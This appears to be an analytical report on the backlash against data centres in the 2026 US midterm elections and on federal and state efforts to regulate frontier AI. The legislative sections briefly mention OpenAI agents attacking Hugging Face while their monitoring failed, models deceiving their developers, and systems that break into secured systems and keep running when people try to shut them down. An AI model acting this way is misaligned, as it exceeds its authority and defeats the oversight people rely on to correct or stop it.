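Both parties probably had the election in mind. House Democrats had voted almost unanimously for a bill that their Senate colleagues called a fraud two weeks later, and Republicans had scheduled the vote as senators were leaving to campaign. Democrats did have an alternative in Heinrich's GRID Savings Act, which would direct the federal energy regulator to make very large users pay for the facilities that connect them to the grid. Even under this bill, companies could choose whether to fund improvements to the main transmission network in exchange for service on it, according to EIN Presswire's *Heinrich Introduces Legislation to Ensure Large Users of Electricity Pay*. Siegel (2026) reported in *Heinrich releases data center energy plan* that Heinrich planned to push his legislation if Democrats took the Senate, which they have since done.

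### How much of the opposition is fear of AI

Sanders sees halting data centre construction as a way to slow AI down, and his bill begins with the dangers of AI rather than with electricity use. Its findings cite Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI will "wipe us out", along with a 2023 open letter that asked laboratories to pause their largest training runs. At the launch, Sanders called AI "literally an existential threat to the existence of the human race", according to NOTUS's *Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez Want to Halt Data Center Production*.

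Few other politicians describe them that way. Ramaswamy's halt would end when data centres gave their neighbours free power, and Abbott's pauses would end when officials finished an audit. Neither man asked anyone to show that AI is safe before construction resumed. Residents raise similar concerns. A 78-year-old retiree in Lordstown told the village council that he could not afford a bigger electric or water bill.

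Many Americans also oppose data centres outside their own communities. In the ABC News poll, 72% were against one in their own community and 66% were against building more anywhere in the country. Someone in Maine has no local reason to oppose a project in Texas. Worries about the climate could explain some of this national opposition, and so could fears about AI, though not necessarily fears of extinction. Niquette and Cook found widespread concern that AI would destroy jobs. Millay thinks voters who see a politician supporting data centres ask how they can trust him with their jobs.

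Doubts about AI can also make people less willing to put up with ordinary nuisances. A town may accept noise and heavy water use from a factory whose products it values. FOX 35's *Florida law shields utility customers from data center costs* reports DeSantis's complaint that much of the power was going to "consumer-facing slop". People who agree with him have little reason to accept even a small increase in their bills, whether or not they think AI is dangerous.

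Early evidence from Oregon suggests that charging data centres more for electricity may not be enough to ease opposition to them. One of the state's utilities has made data centres pay more and households less, yet Governor Tina Kotek, a Democrat, halted state permits for data centres and called for a longer moratorium. The 1.3% saving may be too small for people to notice, especially if they are also worried about water or the climate.

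## Data centres and AI in the 2026 US midterm elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026, and commentators soon credited the backlash against data centres. Voters clearly dislike data centres, but it is much less clear that this gave Democrats control of Congress, because the party also campaigned against high prices, corruption and Trump.

Democrats have won at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House of Representatives, 45 more than they held on election day, according to *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (The Korea Times, 2026). Three House races were still open on 2 December, with a recount in Minnesota and two runoffs in Louisiana, according to *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats* (Skinner, 2026). *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip* (Hanson, 2026) puts the party's Senate total at 56 of 100,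 including two senators who caucus with the Democrats but aren't members of the party.

Democrats also took the governorships of three states where companies are building many data centres. Gina Hinojosa beat Greg Abbott in Texas, Amy Acton beat Vivek Ramaswamy in Ohio, and Keisha Lance Bottoms beat Rick Jackson in Georgia. All three winners had taken a hard line on data centres (PBS News, *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead*, 2026).

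Data centres could have decided control of Congress only if they accounted for many of the seats Democrats gained. Democrats would still have a House majority without 41 of their 45 gains. They gained nine Senate seats, by American Journal News' count, and would still have a majority there without five of them. Data centres could more easily have decided a single close race, where a small number of voters can change the result.

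### What voters told the exit polls

The most quoted evidence comes from an exit poll. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, report that 23% of voters told NBC News that data centres were "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor, which gives the 56% in the headlines. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* describes the same answers as being about "AI and data centers". That would be a broader question, since someone afraid of losing a job to AI could call that a major factor without caring where data centres are built.

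A question like this lets voters call any number of issues "major", so it doesn't show which one mattered most. Nazzaro and Frazin note that the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy all ranked higher. In CBS News' own exit poll, data centres were also a major factor for more than half of voters but not the most important one (*Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*). Before the election, only 6% of voters in one national poll named AI among their two most important issues.

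Voters can also call data centres a "major" factor without changing their vote. The political scientist Barbara Trish said that about two thirds of the 56% were Democrats and one third Republicans (in *Voters rejected AI data centers in dozens of communities*). That means about 19% of all voters were Republicans who called data centres a major factor. Yet CBS News found that Republicans voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates, even though most of them opposed having a data centre nearby. Many of the Democrats in the 56% would presumably have voted Democratic anyway.

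People are also poor judges of their own motives. After months of advertisements about data centres, a voter who had always disliked Trump might name them as a reason for his vote because they were fresh in his mind. Exit polls also have sampling errors. Edwards-Levy (2025), in *CNN exit polls find voters in key races dissatisfied with Trump*, explains that pollsters combine interviews at polling places with thousands done beforehand, then adjust the figures to match the final results. The earliest numbers, which get the most attention, are published before that adjustment.

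An August survey of 1,000 adults offers somewhat better evidence. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, an article in The Conversation by the researchers who ran the survey, reports that 48% of those who opposed a local data centre planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican. Opponents were still more likely to favour Democrats after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics, so the difference is not simply because Democrats dislike data centres more.

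But anger about electricity bills could make someone both oppose data centres and vote against the president's party. The researchers also interviewed people only once, rather than several times during the campaign, so they could not see whether anyone turned against data centres before turning against Republicans.

### Newsweek's count of defeated Republicans

The day after the election, Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reported that the lawmakers most supportive of AI were the most likely to lose. Newsweek had scored every member of Congress from 1 ("AI Skeptic") to 5 ("AI Booster") based on their votes and public statements. Thirteen of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost by then were boosters.

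That figure means little without the share of boosters among the Republicans who won, which Newsweek did not give. If, for example, 165 of 190 House Republicans seeking re-election had been boosters, and 15 of the 190 had lost for reasons unconnected with AI, about 13 of the losers would still have been boosters. The real share may well be high, because the average Republican in Congress scored 3.64 on data centres, which Newsweek calls "Lean Booster", compared with 1.97 for the average Democrat.

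The Senate figures are weaker still. Newsweek wrote that two of five defeated Republican senators, "or 60 percent", had booster scores, but two of five is 40%. The 60% figure is right only if it includes Darline Graham of South Carolina, whom the article mentions for the AI money she received rather than for her score.

Newsweek did not report controlling for other factors that affect elections, such as how competitive a district was. The scores also covered safety, jobs, regulation and national security, so a "booster" was not necessarily enthusiastic about data centres. Two of the defeated boosters, Gabe Evans of Colorado and Jon Husted of Ohio, had led the effort to pass the Ratepayer Protection Act. Eight days later, *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026) cited the same finding as evidence that voters' concerns had influenced the results. The finding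 would be good evidence if boosters had lost more often than other Republicans in equally competitive districts, but nobody has published that comparison.

### The local ballot measures

Local ballot measures were the most direct test of opinion on data centres, because people voted on a proposal rather than a candidate. Voters in ten states decided 41 such measures on 3 November and favoured new limits or requirements in 40, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*. Ohio had 21 of the measures, and the rest were in California, Florida, Illinois, Kansas, Maine, Nevada, New Jersey, North Dakota and Wisconsin.

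Other counts differ a little, depending on what they include. Chen's *Election results 2026* cites a tally by the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia, which lists at least 50 measures for the whole year. By 4 November, voters had decided 47 of them, all but one in favour of limits.

Trish puts the average margin of victory at 49 percentage points and notes that strongly Republican Edgewater in Florida and strongly Democratic Alhambra in California both voted to prohibit data centres. Supporters of the measures also seem to have had much less money than their opponents. An activist group quoted in Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) says technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1. The group has an interest in making the victory look remarkable, but even a much smaller spending gap would make it hard to attribute the result to one-sided advertising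 against data centres.

The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* has a misleading headline, because no state voted on a statewide ban and many of the local measures were much milder. They ranged from advisory votes to outright prohibition:

- The Ohio cities of Urbana and Hubbard banned data centres with 76% and 77% of the vote, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*.
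- A measure in Kansas banned data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day for ten years, unless voters reverse it.
- Several measures, mainly in the Midwest, limited only projects above a certain demand for power, typically 25 megawatts.
- Some measures merely imposed a pause, such as one of 180 days.

A Washington Post editorial, summarised in The Week's *Data centers*, argued that voters were "demanding better terms" rather than rejecting data centres. That explanation fits the pauses and thresholds well, since a resident who wants a better deal from developers could sensibly vote for a 180-day pause. It does not fit the bans in Urbana and Hubbard.

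Harwood, a North Dakota town of about 800 people, was the exception. Its voters rejected a requirement to hold public hearings before approving large industrial projects. A data centre was already under way, and local leaders persuaded residents that restrictions would cost the town revenue. The outcome suggests that people may judge a data centre differently once they expect to benefit from it, though one small town is not much evidence.

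The towns that voted were not a random sample of the country, because citizens' initiatives put more than half the measures on the ballot, and people tend to organise these where opposition is already strong. Only 265,967 people voted on the measures, 77% of them for restrictions, according to Slade, Stockton and colleagues in *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*. More than 100 million Americans voted in each of the previous two midterms, so probably well under 1% of voters in 2026 voted on one of these measures. Still, national polls also show large majorities against local data centres, so the results probably reflect the direction of national opinion.

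They are much less useful for explaining why Democrats won. A Republican in Edgewater could vote on the same ballot to keep data centres out and to elect a Republican congressman. Voters had less reason to switch parties over the restrictions when support for them was strong in both parties.

### Prices, Trump and the usual midterm losses

Democrats would probably have gained seats even if nobody had built any data centres. The president's party has lost House seats in every midterm since the Second World War except 1998 and 2002. Democrats gained 40 seats in 2018, Trump's first midterm, when hardly any voters had heard of the dispute over data centres.

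Democrats gained 45 seats in 2026, compared with 40 in 2018, but the 2026 victory was larger than that difference suggests. They started with 214 seats, up from about 195 in 2018, so they had already won many of the easier ones. The election was worse for Republicans than a typical midterm, which The Korea Times attributes to anger over prices and the war with Iran, along with concern about corruption. Data centres may also have contributed, but it is hard to separate their effect from these other causes.

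Data centres are also hard to separate from the other causes. Newsweek quotes Larry Huynh, a Democratic consultant who works on AI, as saying that the election was "about costs and corruption". He argued that voters saw data centre builders getting tax breaks while their own electricity bills rose. On this account, data centres helped Democrats by giving voters a visible example of problems that already angered them.

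Voters may also have blamed data centres for increases in household bills that had other causes, since data centres do not seem to have raised bills in most of the country so far. If so, anger over bills would have hurt Republicans even without data centres. Data centres would then have influenced what Democrats talked about more than how many votes they won.

Aidan Yao of the Amundi Investment Institute went much further, telling Reuters that the elections looked more like a referendum on AI than on Trump. Exit polls cast doubt on this, because voters ranked several other concerns above AI. His view is easier to understand coming from an investor, because AI shares fell sharply after the election.

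### What the Ohio races can show

Ohio seems at first to be the best evidence that data centres mattered as an election issue. The state has more than 250 data centres, and Trump won it by 11 points in 2024. Amy Acton nevertheless beat Vivek Ramaswamy by 51% to 45%, becoming the first Democrat in 20 years to win the governorship, according to Mother Jones' *Amy Acton Defeats Vivek Ramaswamy in Ohio governor's contest* (2026).

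However, no major candidate in Ohio wanted to let construction continue as before. Acton proposed a conditional moratorium in July, and Ramaswamy announced his own in August. Even the Libertarian candidate, Don Kissick, wanted one, according to News 5 Cleveland's *All candidates for Ohio governor have this in common*. The result therefore cannot show that voters preferred a moratorium to continued construction.

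The result could show whom voters believed. Ramaswamy had praised Ohio's "AI data center boom" in 2025, and Acton used his words in an advertisement in the last week of the campaign. WVXU's *Candidates for Ohio governor focus on data centers* (2026) reports that a group supporting Ramaswamy responded with an advertisement about Acton's investments in technology companies that had data centres in Ohio. Her campaign said she had sold her individual shares in April. Ramaswamy had many more such holdings, according to News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio candidates seeking to regulate data centers both invest in them*. Both campaigns had access to private polling and evidently thought the issue could still win votes, but campaigns often misjudge what will persuade people.

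Ramaswamy had other problems. In October he ran an advertisement in which Acton's estranged mother called her a liar. Acton had not seen her mother since 1978, the year a grand jury indicted Acton's stepfather for raping her when she was 12. Governor Mike DeWine and Husted, both Republicans, condemned the advertisement, but Trump supported it, according to CBS News' *Democrat Amy Acton wins Ohio governor's race, defeating Republican Vivek Ramaswamy*. Mother Jones' reporter thought a more likeable Republican would probably have won. Skinner (2026), in *Amy Acton beats Vivek Ramaswamy, defying GOP attack ad*, also cites Trump's falling approval rating and frustration over the cost of living.

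Ohio's Senate race is more informative because data centres did divide the candidates. Sherrod Brown, a Democratic former senator, attacked Husted over data centres and blamed him for giving their owners tax breaks. Brown won by 50% to 45.1%, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections*. In Alaska, by comparison, Mary Peltola beat a Republican senator in a race that Hanson says was mostly about the cost of living.

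| Race | Trump's lead in 2024 | Democrat's lead in 2026 | Change | Role of data centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio governor | 11 points | 6 points | 17 points | Both candidates wanted a halt |
| Ohio senator | 11 points | 4.9 points | 16 points | Democrat made them a main theme |
| Alaska senator | 13.1 points | 4.3 points | 17 points | Living costs dominated instead |

All three changes were nearly the same, and the one in Ohio's Senate race was slightly the smallest. It should have been the biggest if data centres had moved a large number of votes. But other differences between the candidates could have hidden an effect of a few points. For instance, Husted was a sitting senator, while Ramaswamy had never held elected office.

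If about one Ohio voter in 40 switched from Husted to Brown because of data centres, those voters decided the Senate seat. It is quite possible that data centres lost Husted the seat without having much influence on the national result.

The results of the Texas and Georgia governors' races also have several possible explanations. Hinojosa attacked Abbott's pause on permits as a pause "in name only", and the advocacy group Public Citizen found that his officials were still issuing some. Abbott lost after changing his position, much as Ramaswamy did. Voters may have distrusted these late changes, or both men might have lost by more without them. The candidates differed more clearly in Georgia, where Bottoms wanted a moratorium and Jackson wanted to leave decisions to local officials. Jacobson notes in *Ballot box uprising reveals 'thorny issue' likely to aggravate GOP for years* that Democrats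 also won control of the commission that regulates Georgia's largest power company. Voters angry about electricity bills had an especially good reason to vote in that contest, because the commission sets those bills.

### Where the money went

AI companies and investors put a lot of money into the elections, partly through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the industry's best-known super PAC, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It wanted light national rules instead of separate state laws. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group, Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards.

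Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its first target. Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, had sponsored the state's law on frontier AI safety and was seeking the Democratic nomination for a House seat in Manhattan. But the group's allies ran advertisements about his former job at the data company Palantir and about Palantir's work for the immigration authorities, which many Democrats dislike. They evidently thought an attack on his AI law would be less effective. The contest is a poor guide to what Americans think of AI regulation, because the campaign was not openly about AI and only Democrats could vote in the June primary.

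The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that by June, AI companies had spent tens of millions of dollars to support friendly candidates and defeat those who wanted to regulate the industry. Some companies gave to both parties. American Journal News reported that Republican campaign groups kept taking donations from Amazon, Meta and OpenAI after data centres became unpopular.

Elon Musk spent far more than any of these companies is known to have. Capital B puts his spending on Republicans, conservative groups and candidates who favoured AI at $474 million, a record for an individual donor in one election cycle. Slade and colleagues, who write for a group critical of big technology companies, say $224 million of it went to Texas, where both of his preferred candidates lost. Musk also supports Republicans for reasons unrelated to AI, so not all of this should be counted as AI money.

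Newsweek reported that campaigns and outside groups aligned with the Democrats spent $140 million on advertisements against data centres.

| Recipient or cause | Reported money | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Musk's preferred candidates in Texas | $224 million from Musk | Both lost |
| Ramaswamy, Ohio | $79.2 million more in advertising than Acton had | Lost |
| Graham, South Carolina | $4.5 million in AI money | Lost |
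| Democratic advertising against data centres | $140 million | Gains in many states |

The table shows that these candidates lost despite heavy financial support. It does not show that the money hurt them, because donors often give most to candidates who are already in trouble. In Graham's case, her opponent, Annie Andrews, used the money against her, calling her "Data Center Darline" and portraying her as Trump's puppet.

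Slade and colleagues count at least 47 winning congressional candidates who supported a federal moratorium on data centres, 17 of whom took seats from Republicans. Like Newsweek's analysis, theirs does not include the number of moratorium supporters who lost. Democrats won almost everywhere that year, so nearly any policy popular with Democrats would have had many winning supporters.

### Bills and jobs rather than extinction

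Few candidates seem to have campaigned on the danger of AI killing everyone. By August both parties were running advertisements against data centres, and Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) lists electricity rates, water use and jobs as the main concerns. Brown told Ohioans that Husted had given away $2.5 billion to "out of state corporations and billionaires". Ken Paxton, the Republican who lost the Texas Senate race, talked about chatbots that endanger children. Bernie Sanders described AI as an existential threat when he proposed his national moratorium, but he was not up for election in 2026. The winners who supported a moratorium did not need to share that fear, because a moratorium also appeals to people worried about their power bills.

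Opposition to data centres was also partly about AI itself. CBS News found that voters who thought AI did more harm than good opposed local data centres, while those who thought it would help society were more open to them. When respondents to the August survey explained their views, 28% cited environmental harm, 15% their quality of life, 13% a broad distrust of AI and the industry, and 10% utility costs. One of those who distrusted AI wanted it "proven safe" before anyone deployed it on a huge scale. Joseph Lopez, a Republican strategist in Texas, told Jacobson that data centres had become a "concrete local embodiment of the broader AI anxiety".

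That anxiety is about much more than extinction. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI and once managed a Republican senator's campaign, described voters' fear that AI will replace them and take away their livelihoods. Most Democrats had campaigned on modest measures, such as making data centres pay for their own power. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, went further and said her party's first priorities should include a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, according to Sunnucks in *Blue blowout*.

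## How the divisions shape law in Congress and the states

The ban on superintelligence that Yassamin Ansari wants would need President Trump's signature, or enough Republican votes to override his veto. Congress has not passed any binding safety law for frontier models. Several states have, and since 2025 the White House and much of the technology industry have been seeking pre-emption, a federal law or action that overrides state laws on the same subject.

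### The failed freeze on state AI laws

In 2025 Republicans wrote a ten-year freeze on state AI laws into a large budget bill. The Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That margin exaggerates the opposition, because even Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had championed the freeze, voted to remove it after a compromise with a colleague collapsed. Later that year he and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, pushed for similar language in the annual defence bill, but Congress rejected that too, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*.

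Trump then tried to override state AI laws without Congress. A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, because only the Constitution, an act of Congress or a regulation authorised by such an act can override it. His order of 11 December 2025 instead set up a Justice Department task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some leftover federal broadband money.

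In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) tried a third method, proposing a policy statement under which federal rules would override a law like Colorado's wherever they conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to pre-empt state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) indicates that by late November neither the task force nor the FTC's theory had produced a court ruling.

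Lawsuits may have helped weaken Colorado's 2024 AI Act. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the law, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed a milder replacement that mainly requires companies to notify people. The lawsuits were probably not the only reason, because Polis had had doubts about the original law since he signed it, and legislators had already postponed it once. In Connecticut, Governor Ned Lamont signed a broad AI law in 2026 even though the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, had asked him to veto it.

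### Why some Republicans defend the states

The White House has also opposed state bills written by Republicans. Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator and former Google sales manager, proposed a bill requiring developers of the largest models to publish safety plans and report incidents to the state within 15 days, and allowing whistleblowers to sue. A House committee approved it without dissent. On 12 February the White House told the state senate's Republican leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", and the bill died in the senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Fiefia later beat a sitting state senator in the June primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. Primary voters had other things to consider, but his dispute with the White House evidently did not ruin his standing with Republicans.

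Fiefia partly makes the traditional conservative case for federalism. At a debate in Washington on 1 December, he called states "laboratories of democracy" that can try out rules before Congress adopts them. He also argued against a proposed three-year freeze on state laws, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, also reports that Fiefia plans to bring his Utah bill back in the coming session.

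Other Republicans care less about federalism than about who benefits from the freeze. Steve Bannon calls Trump's alliance with technology companies "crony capitalism" and thinks it threatens the jobs of Trump's supporters. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri worries about children, jobs and safety. A strict federal law might satisfy both men, but Fiefia would still want states to keep their powers over deepfakes, fraud and children's safety online. He accepts that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, the part of AI law most relevant to the risk of extinction.

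The industry argues that companies cannot follow 50 sets of rules. Matt Schruers, who heads the CCIA, pointed to online safety laws that require websites to check users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do so. He said such contradictions hurt small businesses most. His group estimates that pre-emption would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, but the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions.

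Schruers has a point about AI law in general, since states enacted 131 AI bills in 2025 alone. His argument is much weaker for frontier models, because only a few states have laws on them and those laws are similar.

### What the state laws on frontier models require

California passed the first of these laws, SB 53, in September 2025. State senator Scott Wiener had failed with a tougher bill the year before, according to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*. SB 53 mostly requires openness. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million.

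The legislature's version of New York's RAISE Act, sponsored by Alex Bores, would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before signing the bill, Governor Kathy Hochul obtained changes that removed this prohibition and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The signed law is close to California's. Illinois has since passed its own law, SB 315.

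None of these laws requires a developer to show that it can control a model, but they can make some incidents harder to cover up. California requires developers to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. The Hugging Face incident injured nobody, so OpenAI would not have had to report it under that rule, although another part of the law covers models that deceive their developers.

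### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal proposal comes from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. In June 2026 they published a 269-page draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, with twice-yearly audits for the largest developers, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). It would also have frozen state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. A letter against the freeze was signed by 203 state lawmakers, including Fiefia.

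On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which is confined to frontier models. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. The bill covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model, and Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out duties that grow with the developer's size:

- Every frontier developer publishes a report on each new model's capabilities and risks, and tells the government about critical safety incidents.
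- A developer with revenues above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a safety framework, follow it and undergo an independent audit every year.
- A developer with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years must also hire a licensed "independent verification organisation", which can examine its unredacted records at any time.

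A developer that broke these rules could face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. If a verification organisation found an "imminent catastrophic risk", it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, renewable if the danger continued. The developer could challenge the order in court. Violating it would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation would be a crime.

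This would go well beyond the voluntary White House Accord. The bill would also cover models that a company uses only internally, as OpenAI was doing when its agents attacked Hugging Face. Unlike California's law, it counts "loss of control" as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack.

Under the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), verification organisations would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If a developer expected $5 trillion in benefits from a model with a 1% chance of causing $100 trillion in damage, the model would pass, because the expected loss is $1 trillion. This test has two weaknesses that matter for existential risk: extinction has no agreed monetary value, and a developer optimistic enough about the benefits could justify almost any risk.

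The other weakness is that officials could raise the threshold of 10²⁶ calculations but not lower it. As training becomes more efficient, developers might be able to train a dangerous model with fewer calculations, and the law would not cover it.

In return for these duties, the original bill would stop states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting requirements on developers concerning catastrophic risk. According to the summary, this is aimed at laws like those in California, New York and Illinois. Obernolte's office presents it as a way to prevent a "patchwork" of state rules. State attorneys general could still enforce the federal rules if they opted in.

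After the election, Trahan began to rewrite this part. Under her outline of 19 November, federal law would set only a minimum standard, so a state could keep any law that protects people better. According to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the new version would also require disclosures and audits about recursive self-improvement, and Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes.

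A federal floor would protect states' power to set stricter rules, but it would make the bill harder to pass. The industry and Trump want pre-emption more than anything else from Congress, and a floor would leave companies with much the same variety of state rules as before. Trahan may gain Democratic votes by proposing a floor but lose Republican votes she would need later.

### Other federal bills and the Senate talks

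The table lists other proposals that would regulate developers or their products. It draws mainly on WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

| Proposal | Sponsors | Main content | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate draft on catastrophic risk | John Thune and Ted Cruz (Republicans), Amy Klobuchar (Democrat) | Developers take reasonable precautions; government auditors test products | Talks stalled in September |
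| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu (Democrat), Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Developers keep the ability to shut systems down; the Homeland Security Secretary can order it after certain catastrophes | Introduced in July |
| AI Emergency Button Act | John Kennedy (Republican) | A kill switch in every advanced model sold in the US, which the company controls | Rand Paul (Republican) blocked quick passage |
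| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bernie Sanders (independent), Greg Casar (Democrat) | No superintelligence; pause on advanced AI until a new agency exists | Introduced in September |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Josh Hawley (Republican), Chris Murphy (Democrat) | Legal liability when AI agents hack computers | Proposed |

Republicans disagree among themselves about an AI kill switch as much as they do with Democrats. On 16 September, Paul objected that Kennedy's mandate might cover search engines and software that helps doctors prescribe drugs, and he suggested a committee to study superintelligence instead. Kennedy refused because another study would mean more delay, News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports. Paul's concern about a loose definition is fair, but Congress could fix it by limiting the mandate to frontier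 models. A switch also helps only if someone knows when to use it. OpenAI's monitoring failed during the Hugging Face incident, so a legal duty to have a switch would not have been enough.

The Hawley and Murphy bill could help in cases like OpenAI's, where the laws against computer attacks are hard to use because nobody meant to break in. If victims could sue the developer or operator anyway, companies would have a financial reason to isolate their agents properly.

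Sanders and Casar's bill is the only one in the table that would stop superintelligence rather than manage it. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. The bill's definition of superintelligence includes the ability to speed up AI research, get into secured systems without permission and keep running when people try to shut it down. Some models already do the first two, so the bill's reach depends heavily on how many of the criteria a system has to meet.

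For a while the Senate draft looked the most promising, because Thune leads the Senate's Republicans. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) describes a version under which the Commerce Secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, a "duty of care". The negotiators were also considering a role for federal courts in blocking unsafe models, and barring states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks. Two weeks later Cruz said they had no agreement and that he was "frustrated", according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026).

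By early December, lawmakers still had not agreed on which core ideas to put into a final bill or whether it should override state laws, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

### Anthropic's leaked draft

On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, shows that the bill has much in common with the FRONTIER Act. Developers would test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators would review each developer regularly and report an imminent danger within 72 hours. Both bills set the threshold for government intervention at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured,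 or more than $1 billion in damage.

The differences mostly favour developers:

| | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Need a government licence | Register with the Commerce Department |
| Stopping a dangerous model | Commerce Secretary issues an order, which the company can challenge | Commerce Department must persuade a federal judge in Washington |
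| State laws | No new state duties on transparency, audits or incident reports | Overrides some state laws on the same subjects |

The Next Web reported in October that safety advocates called the draft weaker than the bill already before Congress and objected to the missing licence and the need to go to court. Anthropic replied that the wording on pre-empting state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. The reply did not address the licence or the need to go to court.

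The dispute over courts is the most important of these. A judge can issue a temporary order within a day, but the government would first have to assemble evidence about a model that its developer understands far better than any official. If AI agents can act as quickly as they did in July, a day may be too long. But a president could misuse the power to shut down a company's product. Anthropic has reason to worry about this because its best models were placed under export controls in June, though the Commerce Department withdrew the controls by the end of the month. The FRONTIER Act is a reasonable compromise, since officials could act first but would have to justify their actions soon afterwards.

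It is also unusual for a company to write the law that would regulate it. Anthropic wants binding rules, which most of its competitors have resisted, but lawmakers should still expect any company's draft to suit that company.

### The arithmetic of the new Congress

Democrats will start January 2027 with 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 259 of the 435 House seats. The table shows how many Republican votes they would need if every Democrat voted the same way and nobody was absent.

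| Step | Senate votes needed | Republican senators needed | House votes needed | Republican representatives needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill | 51 | 0 | 218 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 4 | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Override a veto | 67 | 11 | 290 | 31 |

Finding four Republican senators should be possible. Even Cruz says he hopes the parties can find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk" in the next Congress. Democrats could also abolish the 60-vote rule by a simple majority, but that would not help them overcome a veto.

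Overriding a veto is much harder, because a quarter of the Senate's 44 Republicans and nearly a fifth of those in the House would have to vote against their own president on a subject he cares about. Trump suggested in September that he would not sign new AI rules, and he has since promised many vetoes of the Democrats' agenda. Before the election, Axios' Zachary Basu judged agreement on federal AI regulation almost unimaginable until early 2029, whoever won. But Trump told CBS in November that he would "absolutely" work with Democrats on AI safety. He might sign a bill that gave him pre-emption if it did not look like a defeat.

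This calculation also depends on Democrats agreeing with each other, and they don't. Some want to ban superintelligence, while others would accept audits. They also haven't decided which committees should write the law. Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado wants a special Senate committee on AI, because after three years of work "there's a perception that we haven't done anything". WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* reports that several future committee chairs were lukewarm, and Cruz said the idea "makes no sense". In the House, some incoming chairs have lobbied against a similar panel to protect their own committees' jurisdiction.

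### What a majority can do without Trump

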